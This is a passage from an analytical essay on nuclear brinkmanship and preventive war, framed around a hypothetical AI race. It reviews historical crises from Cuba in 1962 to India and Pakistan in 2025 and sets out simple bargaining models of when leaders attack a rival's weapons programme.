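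In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser think both camps pay too little attention to which disputes become crises. When states can see a confrontation coming, the weaker or less committed one can stay out of it. The disputes that still become crises are between evenly matched states, so nobody can predict the winner from the two sides' arsenals. This fits Powell's argument that a clear balance of resolve prevents a crisis. If nuclear weapons usually got states what they wanted without a confrontation, the most successful cases would be missing from both datasets.

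*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the results also conflict because nuclear crises don't all follow the same logic, so the answer depends on which cases and methods a researcher chooses. A commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that conclusions about brinkmanship depend on a handful of crises in which leaders took serious risks, and that crises over the Congo or Angola add little evidence.

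On balance, the data give a leader little reason to expect that a larger arsenal would win a confrontation over AI, and some reason to expect that a nuclear-backed demand would fail. But none of the cases in these datasets involved a demand to end a project that might produce superintelligence. If the brinkmanship model is right, such stakes would matter more than the number of warheads.

### Pretending to be mad

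A leader can also try to look as though he doesn't mind the risk. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a reprint of one of the 1959 lectures, lists four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. He can commit himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler succeeded at the last of these because he really was irrational.

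Ellsberg repeated two of the lectures in Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard. Casselman reports a claim that Kissinger later used many of the ideas in government. The phrase "madman theory" comes from Richard Nixon, according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything, including use nuclear weapons, to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, apparently so that Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to settle. The Soviet leaders made no visible concession, and the United States stayed in the war until 1973.

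Donald Trump's threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea in August 2017 had a more ambiguous result. North Korea tested its most powerful bomb that September and a long-range missile in November. The next year Kim Jong Un suspended tests of both and met Trump, but he kept his weapons. Trump's threats may have frightened Kim into talking, or Kim may equally have felt ready to talk because he had just shown that his missiles could probably reach the United States.

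Ellsberg's bank teller illustrates a weakness in the theory. The teller pays because he expects to be safe afterwards. Suppose he thinks the woman is so unstable that there is a 30 per cent chance she will throw the acid even if he pays. His expected loss from paying is then 44 rather than 20 (counting the acid as a loss of 100 whether or not he pays), so he should resist unless he thinks the chance of acid after a refusal is above 44 per cent. A leader who wants to gain from seeming mad must therefore seem dangerous if a rival resists and trustworthy if the rival gives in, and few people can do both.

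A leader who seems mad can also provoke the attack he is trying to avoid. If a rival starts to think that leader is likely to launch a nuclear strike, the estimated risk may exceed the critical risk at which the rival would strike first. Nixon could bluff more safely because Soviet leaders had little prospect of destroying the American arsenal. The same bluff would be much more dangerous against a government that feared losing its own vulnerable missiles.

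### What leaders don't know or control

The threshold is only useful to a leader who can estimate the risk, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory sponsored a study of four approaches to estimating the chance that deterrence will fail: historical cases, expert opinion, the methods engineers use to assess the risk of accidents in complicated systems, and complexity theory. None of these can draw on past nuclear wars between nuclear powers, because there have been none. A president deciding whether a blockade carries a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent risk would rely mostly on judgement.

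A leader learns little about the risk of war from surviving a crisis. Schelling compares it to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which is no reason to think the game is safe. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of confrontation carries a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of war. After one peaceful outcome, he should still give the higher figure a 45 per cent chance of being right. After five, he should still give it about 26 per cent.

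Not knowing the odds might make leaders more careful. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that when probabilities are highly ambiguous, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. In an ordinary dispute, that would favour conceding, because nuclear war is clearly the worst outcome. In an AI race, it could favour refusing to concede, because a leader might dread the unknown consequences of a rival's superintelligence as much as the unknown chance of war, and exaggerate both.

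The model also assumes that leaders can lose control of events. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* notes that Schelling's theory depends on a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Mueller is sceptical about accidental wars, so he would presumably see less risk for a brinkman to exploit. But a threat can work even when the real danger is small, if the rival believes the danger is serious. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without either side coldly deciding to start it.

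Leaders themselves may also add an element of chance. Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that emotions can make bargaining unpredictable in ways that a cost-benefit calculation would miss. A frightened or humiliated leader could then order an attack that he would have rejected when he worked out his threshold.

Neither leader sets the level of risk alone. Suppose each takes a step that he thinks adds a 5 per cent chance of war, without knowing what the other is about to do. If the two dangers are independent, the total is almost 10 per cent. If neither leader was willing to go above 8 per cent, both have now exceeded their limits, and they may not find out in time to turn back.

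## How much nuclear risk have leaders accepted in past crises?

Leaders have often accepted some risk of nuclear war, but usually less deliberately than the theory of brinkmanship suggests. Most entered a crisis expecting the other side to give way or respond mildly, found that they were wrong, and looked for a way out. In the best-known estimate by any leader, John F. Kennedy guessed that the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even. But he made that estimate afterwards, and during the crisis he offered a secret concession rather than find out whether Khrushchev would back down without one.

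### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

In the spring of 1962, Nikita Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes two aims, protecting Cuba and creating a balance of fear with the United States. Both are plausible, since Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, the CIA was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro, and the United States had missiles in Turkey and a huge nuclear lead. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo, and the Soviet Union about 250.

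Khrushchev's plan to put missiles in Cuba depended on hiding them until they were ready. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) describes how the commander of the Soviet missile forces travelled to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert. In July the general in charge of the missile division flew over the island and saw that there weren't enough palm trees to conceal the weapons. Khrushchev never heard this and went ahead, believing the operation would stay secret.

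Kennedy had misjudged Khrushchev too. According to a speaker at a JFK Library (2007) forum, Kennedy had accepted his experts' view that putting nuclear weapons in Cuba would be wholly inconsistent with Soviet policy. In September he publicly warned that he wouldn't tolerate such missiles, which was easy to say because he didn't expect to have to act on it. After a spy plane photographed the launch sites in October, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care, since a missile from Cuba would be no deadlier than one from the Soviet Union. But he thought that doing nothing after his warning would encourage Khrushchev to try something bolder, probably in Berlin.

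### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

Kennedy debated his response in secret for almost a week. His speechwriter Ted Sorensen told the Harvard Gazette (2007) that most of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. The case for bombing weakened as they discussed it. The University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* explains that commanders couldn't guarantee to destroy every missile before the Soviets fired any, and that the CIA wasn't sure it had found them all (it had missed some). The military expected to destroy at most 90 per cent of the missiles it knew about. A surprise attack also reminded some advisers of Pearl Harbor.

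Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, thought a blockade was more dangerous than an attack on Cuba. According to Time, he told Kennedy that a blockade would "lead right into war" and was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. When Kennedy asked how the Soviets would react to an attack, LeMay assured him that they wouldn't respond. Kennedy doubted that and thought Khrushchev might seize West Berlin, which the United States could probably defend only by threatening to use nuclear weapons.

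On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. It couldn't remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it gave Khrushchev time to think and left the next move to him. Khrushchev ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back before the blockade took effect. But Kennedy had only postponed the larger risk, because he kept an air strike and an invasion ready for the following week.

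Those plans were more dangerous than Kennedy knew. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had told him there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" in Cuba. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) puts the real number at 43,000 armed troops, some within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantanamo Bay with nuclear cruise missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them.

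At reunions after the Cold War, Soviet veterans said that field commanders in Cuba had been free to fire short-range nuclear weapons at an invasion force without asking the Kremlin. But Soviet documents released later show that Moscow told them during the crisis not to use nuclear weapons without its approval. Moscow might still have been unable to stop a commander who was watching American marines land. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion, he would have run a much larger nuclear risk than he thought.

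### Incidents that neither leader controlled

On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. The local commanders had acted without Moscow's permission. Earlier in the week, Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb the missile battery responsible if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait.

The same day, another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Blanton notes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that the American fighters sent over Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. This was standard procedure, so nobody had decided to arm them that way for this mission. A pilot who met Soviet fighters could have fired the first nuclear weapon of a war to defend a lost plane.

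Near the blockade line, American ships were dropping small depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface. The Americans didn't know that each submarine had a nuclear torpedo. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi 2002) includes an account by Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine B-59. Orlov remembers the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordering his men to prepare the torpedo and shouting that they would die but sink their pursuers. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

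In Orlov's account, Savitsky changes his own mind, so even that account doesn't support the popular story that Arkhipov saved the world by refusing to agree to a launch. The National Security Archive, which published the translation, calls the part about the torpedo order controversial. It also infers from Arkhipov's only known public statement on the subject that he was very unhappy about the revelation. He may have been unhappy because the story was false, or because it was true and embarrassed a colleague. There was danger even if Orlov is wrong, because an exhausted captain with no contact with Moscow had a nuclear weapon and reason to think he was under attack.

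### Castro's letter and the secret trade

Castro expected an American attack within days. He told Khrushchev in a letter of 26 October, which the JFK Library reproduces in English, that if the Americans invaded and occupied Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. An invasion, he wrote, would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever". Khrushchev took this as a request for a nuclear first strike. The letter may have strengthened his wish to end the crisis, since he had sent the missiles partly to protect Castro, who now seemed ready to see Cuba destroyed.

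Khrushchev had already offered in a private letter to Kennedy to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove theirs from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade because it would look like abandoning an ally under threat. Kennedy thought most people would consider it fair and wouldn't understand going to war to avoid it.

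That evening President Kennedy's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert offered a public promise not to invade Cuba, and said privately that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months if the Soviets kept this secret. President Kennedy also prepared a fallback in which the United Nations would publicly propose the trade so that he could accept it. He didn't need it, because Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

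Kennedy's circle then hid the concession. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes an article by two of his confidants that praised him for never losing his nerve and quoted an official who accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich". Stevenson had suggested a trade much like the one Kennedy made. For more than two decades, many Americans therefore learned from the crisis that a president should stand firm at the brink of war, even though Kennedy had ended it partly by making a concession.

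### What Kennedy's odds mean

Sorensen reported in his 1965 biography that Kennedy had put the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war at between one in three and even. People often repeat this estimate imprecisely. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, gives a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, and the Harvard Gazette attributes the whole range to historians looking back. Kennedy's estimate, as Sorensen reported it, was for war, which in 1962 would probably, but not certainly, have become nuclear.

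Kennedy probably did not think the missiles were worth a one-in-three risk of nuclear war. By the formula for a leader's resolve, accepting that risk would make sense only if he thought conceding was about a third as bad as nuclear war, yet he had said that the missiles made little military difference. More likely, he discovered how large the risk was after he had committed himself, and then made concessions to reduce it. He may also have exaggerated the danger afterwards, from relief or because it made his success more impressive.

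Others who were there gave lower odds. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later judged that the risk had been small because both leaders were prudent and in control, though still much too large for comfort. Historians disagree just as widely. The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly* contrasts Theodore Voorhees, who thinks there was never much danger of nuclear war, with Serhii Plokhy. According to the New York Journal of Books' *Nuclear Folly*, Plokhy thinks both leaders "marched from one mistake to another".

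### Berlin, 1961

The year before, Khrushchev had threatened to end Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. He thought Kennedy was inexperienced and would probably give way. Instead, Kennedy called up reserves and asked Congress for more military funding. Bunn notes that Kennedy was briefed on an option for a nuclear first strike and ordered an option that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war". This is close to Schelling's theory in practice, and Kennedy read Schelling's paper on Berlin that summer.

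Kennedy and Khrushchev both accepted a way out of the crisis, though neither could admit to liking it. In August the East Germans built the Berlin Wall, which stopped their people from leaving and so removed much of Khrushchev's reason for pressing his demand. Kennedy said privately that a wall was a lot better than a war. In late October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point after a dispute about officials' papers. Kennedy sent a message through a Soviet intelligence officer, and the Soviet tanks pulled back, followed by the American ones.

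### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island and killed about thirty of them. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to make the Soviets stop pressing China along the border, and to rally Chinese people behind him. He probably expected a limited response. The Soviets counter-attacked, and by late summer they were hinting at strikes on China's nuclear sites.

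The two governments could hardly talk to each other. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing in March, a Chinese operator refused to connect him. In September he and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport and agreed to reopen talks on the border. Chinese leaders still feared an attack so much that they left Beijing in October. Mao had knowingly accepted a border fight with a nuclear power, but he doesn't seem to have understood until months later how large a war he was risking.

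### The 1973 alert

On 24 October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Leonid Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt alone if the United States wouldn't join it. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and other senior officials met late that night and put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert. Nixon, in the middle of the Watergate scandal, didn't attend.

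Kissinger intended the alert as a signal, but it puzzled Soviet leaders, who thought it was out of proportion to Brezhnev's letter. Some wanted to mobilise troops, but Brezhnev decided to do nothing. Egypt dropped its request for Soviet and American troops, and the United Nations sent a force from other countries instead. Brezhnev probably wasn't going to send an army anyway, so the alert may have added a risk without preventing anything. Nixon's officials also took much of that risk for him, so it's hard to tell from the episode how much he would have accepted himself.

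### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already terrible. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that the Soviets feared could hit their command posts within minutes. During the exercise, the Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert with nuclear weapons.

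In 1990 the American president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Sceptics, including the historian Simon Miles, reply that there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders thought NATO was about to attack, and that it was mostly the intelligence services who worried about this. The sceptics have the stronger case about what the leaders believed. But Soviet aircraft did go on alert, and an American response in kind could have made things worse. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Germany, recommended against responding that way, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

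Ronald Reagan didn't knowingly accept any nuclear risk in the Able Archer exercise. He was surprised to learn later that the Soviets might really have feared an attack, and this seems to have made him keener on talks. Able Archer is therefore more useful as evidence about how leaders drift into nuclear risk unknowingly than about how much risk they will accept.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants had occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. The generals who planned the operation apparently thought that India could not retake the posts, and that fear of nuclear war would lead other countries to impose a ceasefire while Pakistan still held them.

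India fought back with artillery and aircraft. But its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, ordered his forces not to cross the Line of Control, even though this made the fighting harder and probably led to more Indian deaths. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington for help. According to one of President Clinton's aides, Clinton asked Sharif if he knew his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and Sharif seemed surprised. Pervez Musharraf, who then commanded the army, denied that it was preparing them. Sharif agreed to withdraw, and Musharraf overthrew him that October.

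### Ukraine, from 2022

Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on alert three days after he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He wanted to keep NATO from joining the war, and he appears to have expected a quick victory. That autumn Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back, and Putin said he would use every means available to defend Russian territory, including land he was about to annex. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that he would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In other accounts, the estimate was for the case where Russian troops were encircled near Kherson.

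The estimate was conditional, so it doesn't mean that American officials thought nuclear use was as likely as not. If they saw a one-in-five chance that the Ukrainians would get that far, for example, the overall risk from that route would have been 10 per cent. Nobody found out whether the estimate was right, because Ukraine's army never threatened to retake Crimea and the Russians withdrew from Kherson in good order in November.

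Joe Biden kept arming Ukraine, but he refused from the start to send American troops and held back some longer-range weapons. His officials privately warned Russia of severe consequences if it used a nuclear weapon. China and India, whose trade Putin needed, also made clear that they opposed nuclear use. Putin has since refrained from using nuclear weapons despite attacks on Russian soil and deliveries of Western weapons that he had warned against. He may have been bluffing, or Western leaders may have increased their help slowly enough to avoid reaching his limit.

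### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) counts this as only the third case of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear powers, after the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999.

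India at first avoided Pakistani military targets and described its strikes as "non-escalatory". Leaving Pakistan's air defences intact may have made India's aircraft more vulnerable, and the Stimson Center finds evidence that Pakistan shot down as many as four. Pakistan then apparently sent drones into India but denied it, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliation as a new attack. Each side thought its own responses were proportionate and was sometimes surprised that the other disagreed.

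Vice President JD Vance said on 8 May that the war between India and Pakistan was none of America's business. The next day he called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, because of intelligence that American officials called alarming and haven't explained. That night India hit at least eleven sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. BusinessWorld reports that the base is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners. Former Indian officers say the strike on the base wasn't meant as an attack on nuclear facilities, but Pakistani leaders could have feared that India was about to destroy their ability to command their nuclear forces. On the morning of 10 May, news outlets reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied it.

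The United States was again involved in ending the crisis. According to the timeline in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief at around eight that morning. Pakistan's head of military operations then tried to telephone his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting and didn't take the call. They spoke four hours later and agreed a ceasefire that afternoon. Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer at the time, says India was determined to achieve its military aims first and had planned more waves of strikes (Hindustan Times, *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*, 2026).

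McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials and officers from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, and that this confidence made them bolder in using conventional ones. India believes it has proved that it can strike Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, while Pakistan believes that its retaliation restored deterrence. One of her interviewees expects the next conflict to start where this one stopped. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center's account, warned in BusinessWorld against concluding that the two countries can fight without the war going nuclear.

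### Crises since May 2025

India and Pakistan haven't fought on that scale since, but *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan* (Bhatnagar, 2026) describes continuing low trust and harsher rhetoric. India also seems to be keeping some of its nuclear weapons readier for use. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that India has deployed 12 warheads in peacetime for the first time, according to ABP Live's *India Hit Sites Linked to Pakistan's Nuclear Program During Operation Sindoor* (2026).

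The American and Israeli war on Iran was still unresolved in November 2026. In the Tehran Times' *World closer than ever to nuclear disaster, Kuznick warns*, the American historian Peter Kuznick says he fears that Israel or the United States might use a nuclear weapon against a deeply buried Iranian site. Pravda.Ru's *Could a US nuclear strike on Iran destroy the global non-proliferation system?* repeats a claim that Trump's administration was considering a strike, but its only source is a social media post by the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, which is very thin evidence. The war also can't show how much risk leaders would run against a nuclear rival, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

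### How leaders get in and out

In most of these crises, the leaders who made the first move expected its consequences to stay limited. Khrushchev expected secrecy, Mao a border skirmish, Pakistan's generals a quick ceasefire and Putin a short war. None of them seems to have estimated the risk of nuclear war and decided the prize was worth it. The leaders who responded, such as Kennedy in 1962 and Vajpayee in 1999, saw the danger more clearly because the crisis had already begun.

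Leaders often dropped earlier demands as the danger became vivid. Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the Cuban crisis, says in WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end Kennedy and Khrushchev "were pretty much on the same side", both trying to get out of a mess they had helped to create. Crises usually ended in a way that let each leader look good to his own public. Kennedy kept his concession over Turkey secret, and in 2025 both India and Pakistan declared victory.

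Castro is the clearest exception to leaders' tendency to look for a way out of a crisis. As an invasion of Cuba seemed closer, he became more willing to see nuclear weapons used, probably because he thought Cuba would be lost anyway. Putin hasn't looked hard for a way out of the war in Ukraine either, and has kept fighting for years, though he has avoided attacking NATO. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was heaviest just before it ended, and the two governments may have stopped partly because each thought it had made its point.

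Leaders also drew different lessons from surviving a nuclear crisis. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct communications link and agreed to limit nuclear tests. The leaders of India and Pakistan came out of their crisis more confident that they could manage the next one.

In nearly all of these crises, leaders could back down by giving up far less than they would have lost in a nuclear war. Kennedy gave up some obsolete missiles, and Sharif a few mountain posts. No leader of a nuclear power in these cases seems to have believed that backing down would leave his country permanently at a rival's mercy. Castro came closest to believing that, but he had no control over the Soviet weapons in Cuba.

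### Prudence or luck?

The optimistic reading is that nuclear weapons make leaders careful. Kennedy resisted his generals and most of his advisers, and didn't retaliate when the Soviets killed an American pilot. Brezhnev ignored a nuclear alert. Vajpayee accepted a harder war to keep it small, and Biden refused to fight Russia directly. Luck seems an unlikely explanation, because these were different men in different political systems and they all stopped well short of what some of the people around them wanted.

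But a careful leader can't prevent an accident he doesn't know about. Dobbs thinks the real risk in 1962 came from chance events rather than from either leader. Blanton thinks disaster was avoided only by "luck and restraint", and notes that senior officials didn't know about most of the dangerous incidents. Kennedy's caution didn't affect what Savitsky did inside B-59, or whether the American fighters over Alaska met Soviet ones.

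The two readings can be reconciled, because leaders' caution lowers the chance that any one incident leads to war, but a long or intense crisis produces more incidents. If a crisis produced five incidents, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the total risk would be almost 10 per cent, even though all five would probably end without war. Kennedy's decision to wait after the U-2 was shot down made that incident less dangerous, but ending the crisis the next day mattered more because it prevented new incidents.

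Some of what looks like luck was also the caution of people lower down. Savitsky, if Orlov is right, was furious and still didn't fire. Perroots left an alert unanswered. It was partly luck that those particular people were on duty, but their fear of nuclear war was probably common among officers. (An automated weapon wouldn't have shared it.)

How cautious leaders were also depended on who they were and what they knew. Several of Kennedy's advisers would have bombed Cuba in the first few days if the choice had been theirs. Kennedy avoided an invasion without knowing that Soviet troops had nuclear weapons to use against it. Leaving a margin for things he didn't know was part of being careful, though one can also call the outcome luck.

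### The crises that ended in nuclear war are missing

No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war, so there are no failures to compare with the successes, and it is hard to know which of the leaders' habits kept the peace. For example, leaders looked for a way out in many of the crises that ended well, but Kaiser Wilhelm and Tsar Nicholas did too in July 1914, when they took fright and exchanged telegrams in the hope of stopping a war that began days later. Bunn also points to wars before the nuclear age as evidence of how leaders can miscalculate. Leaders in 1914 had less reason to expect total ruin, so nuclear weapons may well make the difference, but the crises since 1945 can't prove this because none of them ended in nuclear war.

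The record puts some limits on how dangerous these crises were. Suppose each of the eight carried the same independent risk of nuclear war.

| Risk of nuclear war in each crisis | Chance that all eight would end without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| One in three | 4% |

So crises like these probably do not usually carry the risk that Kennedy described. But a typical risk of 5 or even 10 per cent would fit the record reasonably well, and one crisis could have been far more dangerous than the others. Small risks also accumulate between crises. Bunn points out that a chance of one in a thousand a year adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century.

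Even these figures may understate the risk. If a nuclear war in 1962 had killed most people, far fewer historians, perhaps none, would have been left to write about it. People who can look back on the Cold War are therefore likely to find that it ended without such a war, however dangerous it was. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the absence of such a war as evidence that the risk was low. The problem matters less for smaller nuclear wars. A single Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine, or an exchange of a few warheads between India and Pakistan, would have left billions of people to record it, so the absence of both is evidence of restraint.

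## Have leaders attacked to stop a rival's weapons programme?

Leaders have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes more than a dozen times, but almost always when the target had no nuclear weapons. They have also rejected several proposed attacks, including some on countries without nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't be the only reason they hold back.

### Why fight when a deal would be cheaper?

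War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why leaders don't agree beforehand to roughly the settlement a war would produce.

Imagine two people dividing $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured against the value of what they are fighting over. Both then prefer any peaceful deal in which A's share, *x*, is in the range

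$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still miss such a deal. First, they may know more than the other side about their own strength or resolve, and have reasons to hide or exaggerate it. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians thought, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. Second, there may be a commitment problem, where a deal fails because nobody could make one side keep to it once that side grew stronger.

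### Why a declining state might attack

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

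Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but B is building a new weapon that will cut A's chance to 0.2 from the next period onwards. War costs A 0.1 per period, and A cares about the whole future three times as much as about the present. If A attacks now, it can expect

$$(0.6-0.1)\times 4=2.0$$

B could try to buy A off by giving it everything now, which is worth 1. But once B has the weapon, it has no reason to leave A more than A could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth

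$$1+3\times 0.1=1.3$$

So A attacks, although both sides would prefer a lasting deal. If A got 0.6 in every period, peace would be worth 2.4 to A and 1.6 to B. War would be worth only 1.2 to B, assuming both sides lost the same amount by fighting. But B would want to break the deal as soon as the weapon was ready.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that war can follow even if B is more generous. Suppose B later kept only what it could win by fighting, 0.7 per period, and left A the other 0.3. B's offer would be worth 1.9 to A, still slightly less than 2. Powell shows that, in general, the two sides fight when power shifts from one period to the next by more than they would save by staying at peace. In the example, the shift is worth 0.9 to B, and peace would save the two sides a combined 0.8.

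Now suppose B could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which raises A's losses from war to 0.5 per period. Attacking is then worth only (0.6 − 0.5) × 4 = 0.4 to A. Accepting B's offer of everything now is worth 1, even if A gets nothing later, so A stays at peace.

Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to have this effect. In the example, A stops wanting to attack once its cost of war passes 0.35. If a nuclear war would add 10 per period to that cost, a 2.5 per cent chance of one is enough to deter A. As in brinkmanship, the acceptable risk rises with the stakes. If A thought that ten times as much was at stake, it would attack at any risk of nuclear retaliation below 34 per cent.

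The example assumes that a war would solve the problem permanently, but bombing a weapons programme may only delay it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise theories of this kind for leaving it unclear how fighting would solve the commitment problem unless it destroyed one of the sides. A leader who expects to have to bomb again every few years has to consider the losses from every round of bombing.

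### Attacking on suspicion

In the example, A knows that B is building a weapon, but real leaders often have to guess. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces the work of the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that this uncertainty makes preventive war possible. Most shifts in power large and fast enough to cause a war come from a decision to arm, such as building a bomb. If everyone could see that decision, the threat of attack would deter it. But a state that thinks it can arm in secret may try, and a rival that knows this may attack without proof.

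Suppose A only suspects that B is building the weapon. If B isn't, the balance of power won't change, and the same offer from B is worth 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 to A. A gains 0.7 by attacking if its suspicion is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong. So A should attack if it thinks the chance that B is building the weapon is above about 42 per cent, which means attacking can be rational even when B is probably innocent.

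Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found that Saddam Hussein had no active nuclear weapons programme. An earlier example is the Allied campaign against a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactors. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, commandos first tried to reach the plant in 1942, bombers set back its production by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water in 1944. By then Germany had already dropped out of the race to build a bomb.

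### Proposals that leaders rejected

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so it could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation. In 1946 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy an untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Truman never adopted the idea. He had few bombs at first, American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. He also thought preventive war was wrong, and in 1950 he called it a weapon of dictators.

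Some Americans kept calling for an attack after the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Eisenhower took the idea more seriously than his public remarks suggested. In a September 1953 memo to his Secretary of State, he wondered whether the cost of staying ready for war indefinitely might oblige the United States to consider starting one at the best moment. This resembles another route to war in Powell's article, in which deterring a rival for ever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. But in 1954 Eisenhower formally ruled out preventive war. By then the Soviets could have hit America's allies with nuclear weapons, and perhaps some American cities. He also asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left a ruined country from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

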